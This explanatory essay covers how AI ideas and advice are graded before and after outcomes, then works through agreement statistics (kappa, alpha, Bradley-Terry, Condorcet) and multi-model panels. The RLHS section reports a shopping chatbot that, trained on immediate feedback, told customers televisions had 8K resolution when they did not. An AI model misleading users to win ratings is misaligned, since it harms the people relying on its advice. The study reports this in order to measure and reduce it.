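A few studies have graded the same AI outputs or advice twice, first on how good they looked and later on what happened. The first grade was usually higher. It can still be right, because somebody may carry out a good idea badly or ignore good advice, and a small study can miss a real benefit.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

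*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It started with research proposals from an earlier study by the same researchers, in which experts rated ideas on paper without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The experts preferred the ideas from the AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, for instance to make them more accurate or less biased.

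Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. Each named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them; 24 got AI ideas and 19 got human ones. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Another 58 experts graded the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
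|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers had expected the average AI idea to work reasonably well, but after the experiments they rated its effectiveness between "mixed" and "mostly ineffective". On the final effectiveness scale, 6 means a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means that the method mostly just matches existing ones.

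The AI ideas clearly lost their early lead. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, including by 1.83 points more for effectiveness ($p = 0.003$). But the study is too small to show that the AI ideas ended up worse. If all 181 final reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas finished significantly ahead on everything in the table except novelty. However, the four or five reviews of each project all reflect the same experiments. With one average score per idea, none of the final differences is significant ($p = 0.27$ for effectiveness).

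The reviewers' comments suggest why the early scores were so high. People who read only a proposal often assumed it would work when they graded it. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and added that the method might well be ineffective. Such a score reflects how good the idea would be if it worked, more than how likely it is to work. After the experiments, reviewers could see that a method for making chatbots more empathetic barely improved on a simple prompt. They also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

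The outcome here was a second review, in which experts judged the worth of real experimental results. Nobody waited to see whether other researchers would adopt the methods. The experts also held the experiments to a stricter standard than in the first review. That alone should have lowered both groups' scores, but the human ideas scored almost the same as before on novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

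### What execution and noise could explain

The researchers who carried out the ideas could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They made about three changes per project in both groups. In six AI projects, however, they used cheaper automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human participants. One of these proposals had excited reviewers largely because it promised ratings from native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished paper for not having them. When Si and colleagues excluded these six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further.

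There is little sign that the AI ideas got worse treatment. The final reviewers gave both groups nearly the same score for following the original proposal (6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones) and the same score for code quality. However, people working on AI ideas spent less time, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) examined the original text of all 24 AI proposals and confirmed that seven left an important decision to whoever carried them out. An AI model had first looked for at most one such gap per proposal, so there may be more. In those seven projects, the result depended partly on how the researcher filled the gap. The analysis didn't cover the 19 human proposals, so it doesn't show whether gaps hurt the AI ideas more. The gaps also don't fully excuse the AI system, because leaving out a crucial decision makes a proposal worse.

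Noise matters most for judgements about single ideas. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between early and late scores was −0.02 for novelty, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. The experts' ratings were too noisy for these figures to show much about the value of their first impressions. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) took 98 proposals from the earlier study, repeatedly split each one's ratings into two random groups, and correlated the groups' averages. For novelty, the correlation was only 0.26, which implies a reliability of about 0.42 for the full set of ratings. By the square-root rule, early novelty scores this noisy could not have a correlation above $\sqrt{0.415} \approx 0.64$ with even a perfect measure of the final result. The later reviews were presumably noisy too, and with only 24 AI ideas, a correlation of −0.02 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4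 to 0.4.

Random noise explains the fall in the whole group's scores much less well, because it largely averages out over 24 ideas and nobody had picked these ideas for their high expert scores. Earlier selection could have contributed, since an automatic procedure chose which AI ideas the experts saw. If the procedure favored the same surface features as the experts, it would have passed on ideas that looked better than they were. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that studies of this kind report how many ideas a system generated and how it selected among them.

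Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the size of the drop may be a poor guide to current models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with human researchers and a newer model. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a follow-up by Si and others in which automated systems run the experiments and feed the results back to the model that proposes ideas. Searching for ideas with this feedback beat the baselines, but training on the results could make the model's ideas much less varied. Automation makes outcomes much easier to collect, at least for ideas that a computer can test by itself.

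### Ideas compared with later papers

In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) checked whether other researchers later published something similar to an AI's ideas, which requires no new experiments. A Llama model generated 200 ideas for AI research, 100 with the ability to look up papers from before June 2023 and 100 without any papers. An AI judge rated all 200. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches. Each idea received the score of its best match, based 60% on citations and 40% on whether the paper appeared at a leading conference. Ideas without a match scored zero.

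The judge gave the two sets almost the same average rating, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. When measured against later papers, the ideas that drew on earlier research scored 2.5 times as high as the others, 0.297 against 0.119. Within that set, the ideas that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower against the later papers, with a correlation of −0.29. The judge gave one idea about game theory and groups of AI agents 8 out of 10, but it matched no later paper.

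Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, but an idea scored zero on this outcome if nobody else pursued it within 30 months, however good it was, so a zero could mean that the idea was empty or that it was ahead of its time. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in order to measure whether an idea anticipated real research.

Two other features of the study weaken it. The first set's advantage depends on how close a match has to be, ranging from 1.1 times at a lenient threshold to 3.8 times at a strict one. The Llama model's training data also ran until December 2023, so it may include papers from the first six months of the period the model was supposed to predict. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a safe test would need a model whose training data ended before June.

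In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), an AI judge compared 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version of an idea that researchers carried out, with the results removed, and an untested AI rewrite of an earlier version. The judge preferred the researchers' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other three, its answer changed when the two texts were swapped. The ten verdicts for the rewrites aren't necessarily mistakes, because researchers can pursue the worse of two ideas. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504, which may have helped them. On novelty, the judge favoured the researchers' versions by 19 to 3, so it was not simply choosing whichever text an AI had made sound original.

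### Advice rated before and after its consequences

When developers train an AI system on people's first impressions, it can learn to make a good impression even if the outcome is worse. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers.

The chatbot could see a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each. The customer couldn't see the table and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. During training, a larger language model played the customer. It asked the chatbot questions, bought one of the products or left the shop, and later chose which of two such conversations had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these choices for each type of advice and trained small Llama models to produce conversations like the chosen ones.

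They did this in two ways. In the first, the simulated customer judged the service immediately after deciding what to buy. In the second, called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), the customer first found out whether the product met the requirement. The consequences were simulated too, but nothing the chatbot said about a product could change whether it had 8K resolution. A chatbot that raised false hopes could therefore win the first kind of comparison much more easily than the second.

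A separate score measured how well the customer really did. Leaving without buying scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid £500 when the cheapest suitable television was £400 would score 0.8. When a model trained on immediate judgements, its satisfaction ratings rose while this score fell below zero. In one conversation, that model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

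Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service twice:

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Customer's score | Share who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots received equally good ratings, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The hindsight-trained chatbot's immediate ratings tended to rise with how well customers actually did, but the other chatbot's ratings showed no significant relationship. Training on first impressions seems to have made those impressions less useful as a measure.

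Poor execution and weak uptake can't explain much here, because choosing a product was the whole task and the same people gave both ratings. But the outcome was unusually easy to judge, because a single fact decided whether a purchase was suitable, participants learned it within minutes, and a program could have checked the chatbot's claims against the table. The purchases were also imaginary. An AI judge replaced human raters throughout the training, so the study doesn't directly show how the chatbot would have behaved if trained on human ratings.

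The consequences of the library plan would be much harder to simulate. Simulating a year of the café would require predicting how residents will use it, which is most of what the council wants to find out. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward a chatbot for misleading people, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation. That seems right, but an inaccurate simulation could still train the chatbot to give advice that is honest but bad.

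### Better medical notes and uncertain benefits

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to catch mistakes during patient visits. A language model, GPT-4o, reads what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it. Two studies of the tool measured both how experts rated the care and what happened to patients.

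In the first, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. Doctors who didn't know which visits involved AI read a random sample of 5,666 records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

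The tool may have helped patients as well as reducing treatment errors. Korom and colleagues found that about 3.8% of patients were not feeling better with the tool, compared with 4.3% without it. That is the reduction we would expect if the tool had cut bad outcomes by the same 13% as treatment errors. However, their data can't distinguish a benefit of that size from chance, and about 60% of the patients had no follow-up data.

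How patients feel after eight days is also an imprecise measure of care. The reported figures imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of the visits conducted without the tool, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered felt better. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, and some errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, may cause no harm that the patient notices within a week.

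The expert ratings have a different weakness, because the doctors graded records and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in errors in taking histories and examining patients, but a doctor reading the record can't always tell whether the clinician failed to ask a question or only failed to write down the answer. Pairs of doctors also agreed only modestly on whether a record contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement probably didn't create the difference between the groups, since it would tend to hide one. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors.

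The tool helped more once clinicians acted on its warnings more often. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who never saw the warnings. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the rate fell to about 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards, so a one-month study would mostly have measured clinicians' existing habits.

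#### The randomised trial

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial whose main measure was patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. A treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed more urgent care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Some of these also required judgement, so a panel of Kenyan doctors decided which cases counted, without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

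Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If failure is more common at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics rather than the effect of the tool.

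The experts' ratings of the paperwork favored the tool much more clearly. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence that the tool improved care. I think that goes too far, because the doctors again graded what clinicians had written down. The paper also doesn't state that these doctors were unaware of which clinicians had the tool. The trial found little change in the specific treatments it counted. For example, clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't, although this comparison covered only 315 patients.

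The advice may still have been useful. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only makes suggestions. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified just 28% of the time. If the panel was right, the trial is better evidence of what happens when clinics install the tool than of what would happen if clinicians took its advice.

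An average can also hide a rare but important success. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Njeri, a Penda clinician, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. Njeri credits the tool with preventing a missed diagnosis of a heart defect, and a specialist later confirmed the defect. Such a case could matter more than hundreds of ordinary visits, but it would barely change a 14-day failure rate. It is also weak evidence about the tool's overall effect, because a case in which a distracting or mistaken warning harmed a patient is much less likely to be reported. In the trial, 14 patients died or went to hospital in the group with the tool, compared with 17 in the group without it. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

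## Agreement among independent evaluators as evidence

Few organisations can follow 100,000 patients or wait two years to find out whether advice was good, but most can ask several people or AI systems for a judgement today and see whether they agree. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluators did, what mistakes they could have made, and whether they tended to make the same mistakes.

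### Grading a plan or solving the problem again

The council can ask three architects to *grade* its AI-written library plan by saying whether it is good. It can also ask them to *solve* the problem themselves, giving each architect only the original brief, and then compare their designs with the plan.

Judging a project takes much less time than doing it. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), people judged AI systems' attempts at real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and games. Professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on the projects, but judging one attempt took 11.4 minutes.

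Graders work independently if none of them learns another's verdict before giving their own. But they all read the same text, so a confident sentence in a building plan can mislead three architects in the same way. Architects who work out their own plan from the brief alone never read that sentence, but they can still share a mistake if the brief overstates the floor area or if they all learned from the same textbook.

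Keeping evaluators from conferring is therefore not enough. The mathematics of agreement requires *statistical independence*, which means that one evaluator getting a question wrong doesn't change the probability that the next one will. Panels of AI judges often fall well short of this.

Agreement between solvers is also better evidence than agreement between graders. A grader who can only pass or fail a claim has one way to be wrong, so two mistaken graders always agree. Solvers of an open question can make many different mistakes, so two of them will seldom reach the same wrong number by accident. However, somebody has to decide when two answers count as the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for library designs.

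### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two evaluators each read 100 claims from the plan's research review and decide whether the evidence supports them.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 claims, so their percent agreement is 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. A accepts half the claims and B accepts 60%, so if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of the claims and both would reject $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$, and divides by the most that the evaluators could have gained over chance:

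$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

Kappa is negative when evaluators agree less often than they would by chance.

Researchers use kappa to compare AI judges with people. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from the WebVoyager project that uses screenshots to decide whether an AI agent completed a web task. In its original test, the judge agreed with human labels 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, which together imply a chance agreement of about 51%. But when Rosset and colleagues tried it on other tasks, it passed at least 45% of the attempts that people had marked as failures. The two tests may also have used different underlying models. A kappa describes one judge on one set of items, and it doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly false passes or false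 failures.

Kappa also depends on how clear the question is. The judge that Rosset and colleagues built themselves began with a kappa near zero and reached about 0.7 after 32 experiments. Better marking criteria accounted for roughly half of the gain. An agent might find the right product and then reach a login page it has no password for. It did its part well, but the customer didn't get the product, so Rosset and colleagues grade the execution and the result separately. Evaluators who disagree about such a case may be answering different questions. Clearer instructions can fix that, but they won't settle a disagreement over values.

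Even a kappa of 1 doesn't show that the verdicts are right. The three evaluators who passed long claims and failed short ones agreed because they all judged the claims by length.

### When almost everything fails

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, relies entirely on human evaluators. It has 240 projects, each with a client's brief and the files that a professional delivered. Three evaluators compare these with the AI system's files and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

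"Remote Labor Index" reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on whether an attempt passes. Chance alone could produce agreement that high, because the best AI system in 2025 passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% would agree $0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 95.1\%$ of the time.

The real evaluators almost certainly did better than chance. If 94.4% is the average over pairs of evaluators, then about 8% of attempts split the panel, and in most of these one evaluator passed the attempt and two failed it. Individual evaluators must therefore have passed more attempts than the majority did, roughly 3.5% to 5%. That would put kappa between 0.15 and 0.4, a range that includes the modest figures for the doctors who graded records in Nairobi. The low scores of the 2025 systems are still believable, because the evaluators clearly gave nearly every attempt a fail,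 but the 94.4% agreement is little evidence of how reliably they recognise a success.

AI systems now succeed more often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for its successor in November. At 41.3%, evaluators would agree by chance only about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.88. But evaluators may no longer agree that often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex, and the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still shows the original 94.4% beside the July scores.

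### Scores out of ten

Cohen's kappa compares two evaluators who sort items into categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of evaluators, allows for missing scores, and lets the user choose how to measure the distance between two scores. Here three evaluators score three library designs, and one of them misses a design:

| Design | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
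| Atrium | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 4 | – |
| Tower | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Alpha compares the average distance between scores for the same design, $D_o$, with the average distance between any two scores in the table, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

If distance is the squared difference between scores, $D_o$ is 0.75 (with each design weighted by its number of scores) and $D_e$ is about 12.8, so alpha is 0.94. If the council treats the scores as labels, so that 7 is as far from 8 as from 2, alpha drops to 0.19. Because the same scores can produce such different values, an alpha is hard to interpret unless the person reporting it says which distance they used.

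Alpha also depends on how different the designs are. If the evaluators differ by the same single points as before, but every design scores 7 or 8, alpha is −0.31. Alpha measures how well the evaluators' scores distinguish the designs, so a council choosing among three good designs may get a low alpha from careful evaluators. Alpha can also go up if all three evaluators add two points for attractive drawings.

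### Which of two is better

Many people find it easier to choose between two designs than to score one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such choices into a scale. It gives each design a strength, $s$, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

If evaluators prefer Atrium to Courtyard in eight comparisons out of ten, Atrium is four times as strong as Courtyard. If they prefer Courtyard to Tower two times out of three, Courtyard is twice as strong as Tower. Atrium is therefore eight times as strong as Tower and should beat it in eight comparisons out of nine, although nobody has compared those two.

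But evaluators may then prefer Tower to Atrium, perhaps because they think about cost when comparing those two. No set of strengths fits circular preferences like these. The model also gives two designs equal strength whether everyone is indifferent between them or the town is split, with each half loving one design and hating the other.

Elo scores, which come from chess, use the same model on a different scale. In the Remote Labor Index, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds that an evaluator will prefer the higher-scoring work, and the professionals' work scores 1,000. The strongest system in 2025 scored 509 and the weakest 411, so evaluators should have preferred the stronger one's work about 64% of the time. Evaluators could choose either attempt or call them equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In most disagreements, one evaluator preferred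 an attempt and another called the two equal; evaluators preferred opposite attempts only 5.9% of the time.

A ranking doesn't show whether even the best output is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and set its pass threshold using older systems. On newer systems, the judge's ranking was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's attempts, while people passed 6.25%. For example, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center thinks current AI judges are too clumsy with professional software to do so reliably.

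### Why agreement can point to the truth

The *Condorcet jury theorem*, from 1785, gives the classic reason to trust a majority. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right, and to judges who are independent and equally accurate. If each judge is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the sum is $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$.

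| Judges | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% |

If independent judges are usually right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough judges it is almost certain to be. If they are usually wrong, adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

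The split of the votes also matters. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all be wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. A two-to-one verdict is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge, because two of the votes cancel out. A five-to-four verdict from nine such judges is also right only 70% of the time, so a council that is told only that the majority approved is missing most of the evidence.

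Real panels rarely meet the theorem's conditions. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) used simple models in which individuals observed several cues, some of them correlated. Accuracy kept rising with group size in only a minority of the simulated environments.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone when the judges differ in skill. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites visual perception experiments in which groups beat their best member when the members had similar skill and did worse than that member when their skills differed a lot. Relying on the best judge is possible only if somebody knows who that is.

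#### Finding the better judges

Agreement can help here too. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show that people whose decisions resemble other people's tend to be more accurate. Suppose somebody is right with probability $p_i$, and a colleague with probability $p$. On a yes-or-no question they agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently they agree with probability

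$$p_i\,p + (1-p_i)(1-p)$$

A person who is right 90% of the time agrees with a colleague who is right 70% of the time on 66% of cases, while a person who is right 60% of the time agrees with that colleague on 54%. A council could see that difference without knowing any of the right answers.

Kurvers and colleagues checked this on four sets of real decisions for which the truth was known:

| Decision | People | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
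|---|---|---|---|
| Is there breast cancer in this X-ray? | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Is this skin lesion a melanoma? | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Will this political or economic event happen? | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger? | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Good judges made similar decisions, while poor judges went wrong in many different ways. People selected because their decisions on some cases were similar to others' did better than average on new cases, and 20 to 30 decisions were usually enough to identify these people.

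The method needs judges who are right more than half the time on average. If they are mostly wrong, it picks out the worst of them. It can also fail if some subgroup shares its own errors, for instance because its members trained at the same hospital, although Kurvers and colleagues saw no sign of this in their data. It worked only because the majority was right about most cases. On the cases that most people got wrong, similarity did not identify the people who got them right, so an expert who sees a danger that everyone else has missed will look like a poor judge.

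Asking evaluators how sure they are doesn't reliably show whether the answer they agree on is right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had never spoken to each other and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This was usually more accurate than relying on the better of the two. But people's confidence depended on how common their answer was, not whether it was correct, so on questions that most people got wrong, the method did worse than the better individual. Agreement among three confident evaluators may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

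### AI models as independent solvers

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested agreement between AI models that solve a problem separately. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once each, without seeing any other model's work. Each of Qwen3-235B's solutions got a vote from every other model that had reached the same final answer, and the solution with the most votes won.

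Liu compared this with two ways of using Qwen alone. *Self-consistency* picks the most common of its twelve answers. Self-grading has Qwen score each of its solutions from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the highest score. The last column shows how often at least one of the twelve solutions was correct, and no method could do better than that.

| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-grading | Panel | Best possible |
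|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
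| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

The panel scored highest on all seven benchmarks. Its most striking result, a 20-point gain on AIME 2024, amounts to six problems. The improvement on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it comes from 674 problems. The panel's leads over self-consistency on GPQA and AIME 2025 could be due to chance, and another of Liu's tables gives the panel only 33.3% on AIME 2025. Self-grading beat self-consistency on only one benchmark, by 0.1 points. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem will probably miss it when grading the solution.

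On AIME 2024, asking four models once each worked better than asking one model 32 times. The majority answer of the four models was right 70.0% of the time, while Qwen's most common answer across 32 samples was right 43.3% of the time. Part of that difference could come from the other models being stronger, so Liu also compared panels with the same average accuracy. Mixing models still added 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but it made little difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

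#### A law for panels

Liu predicts how a panel will do from three measurements. They are the members' average accuracy, $a$; the correlation between their errors, $\rho$; and the share of wrong answers that fall on one common wrong answer, $s$. The idea is that some problems are harder for every model, which makes errors coincide, and that some problems have a tempting wrong answer, which makes the errors identical. For a panel of $M$ models, the chance that all of them give the same wrong answer is

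$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the chance that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all choose the tempting answer. Take three models with $a = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$. Then $k = 1$ and the product is $\frac{0.3}{1} \times \frac{1.3}{2} \times \frac{2.3}{3} \approx 0.15$. Multiplying by $0.5^3$ gives about 0.019, so the three models agree on a wrong answer in about 2% of problems.

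The formula also shows why solving can give stronger evidence than grading. On a pass-or-fail question there is only one wrong answer, so $s = 1$. For three evaluators who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right this often:

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible wrong answer ($s = 1$) | 93% | 78% |
| Half of wrong answers coincide ($s = 0.5$) | 99% | 97% |

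The right-hand column is the realistic one. Liu measured average correlations of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. The comparison assumes that solvers are as accurate as graders, which may be false when a problem is much harder to solve than to check.

Liu predicted the panel's accuracy on the seven benchmarks using a version of the formula that allows for several tempting wrong answers. The predictions missed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The largest miss was on AIME 2025, where Liu predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%.

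The reliability of unanimous answers depended heavily on the subject. All four models gave the same answer to 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA they were unanimous on only 13% of the problems, and right on 77% of those. Liu looked at all six of the unanimous GPQA errors and found that the models had been right in two of them but were marked wrong. In the other four, the models shared a habit or an assumption. In one of these, every model gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, which is a difference in units more than an error in chemistry.

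### From exam answers to plans

Every problem in Liu's study had an answer key or a test that a program could run, so we can only infer whether independent solving would work as well for plans and designs. There are reasons to expect it to work less well.

The first difficulty is knowing when two solutions agree. Computer programs can look quite different and do the same thing, so Liu compared them by running them on the same inputs and checking whether the outputs matched. When all four models' programs behaved identically, they passed the final tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the programs differed. Nobody can run a library plan this way, but the council could ask each solver for short answers that it can compare, such as how many quiet seats the library needs or what the roof will cost.

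Even then, different answers don't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong, because a site may suit several good designs. If four models all put the café beside the entrance, that may be the best place for it, or the models may have been trained on many descriptions of libraries with a café there. The council can't use Liu's law to find out which, because somebody has to measure $a$, $\rho$ and $s$ on problems with known answers. Liu recommends a few hundred such problems for each new subject.

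Independent solving suits the factual parts of a plan best. To check the claim that open-plan layouts increase borrowing, the council can give evaluators the study but not the claim, and ask them what the study found and which libraries it covered. They then have to work out the answer without being influenced by the plan's wording.

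## Errors that evaluators share

Suppose the council asks nine AI models whether the evidence supports each claim in the library plan, and all nine accept the claim that "open-plan layouts increase borrowing". Their agreement is strong evidence if they make mistakes independently, but it is worth little more than one model's verdict if they all tend to overlook how few libraries a study covered. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that the user can't tell these cases apart, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong.

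### How many judges a panel is worth

One way to measure shared error is to record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then correlate the records of two judges. The correlation, $\varphi$, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. For example, two judges who each get 30 of 100 claims wrong would share about 9 errors if their errors were independent, and about 17 if the correlation were 0.391.

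The correlation determines how much a panel gains from averaging. Let each of $k$ judges make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\varphi$ be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the panel's average error has $k$ terms for the individual judges and $k(k-1)$ terms for the pairs:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr)$$

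An average of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*, the size of the independent panel that would be equally noisy:

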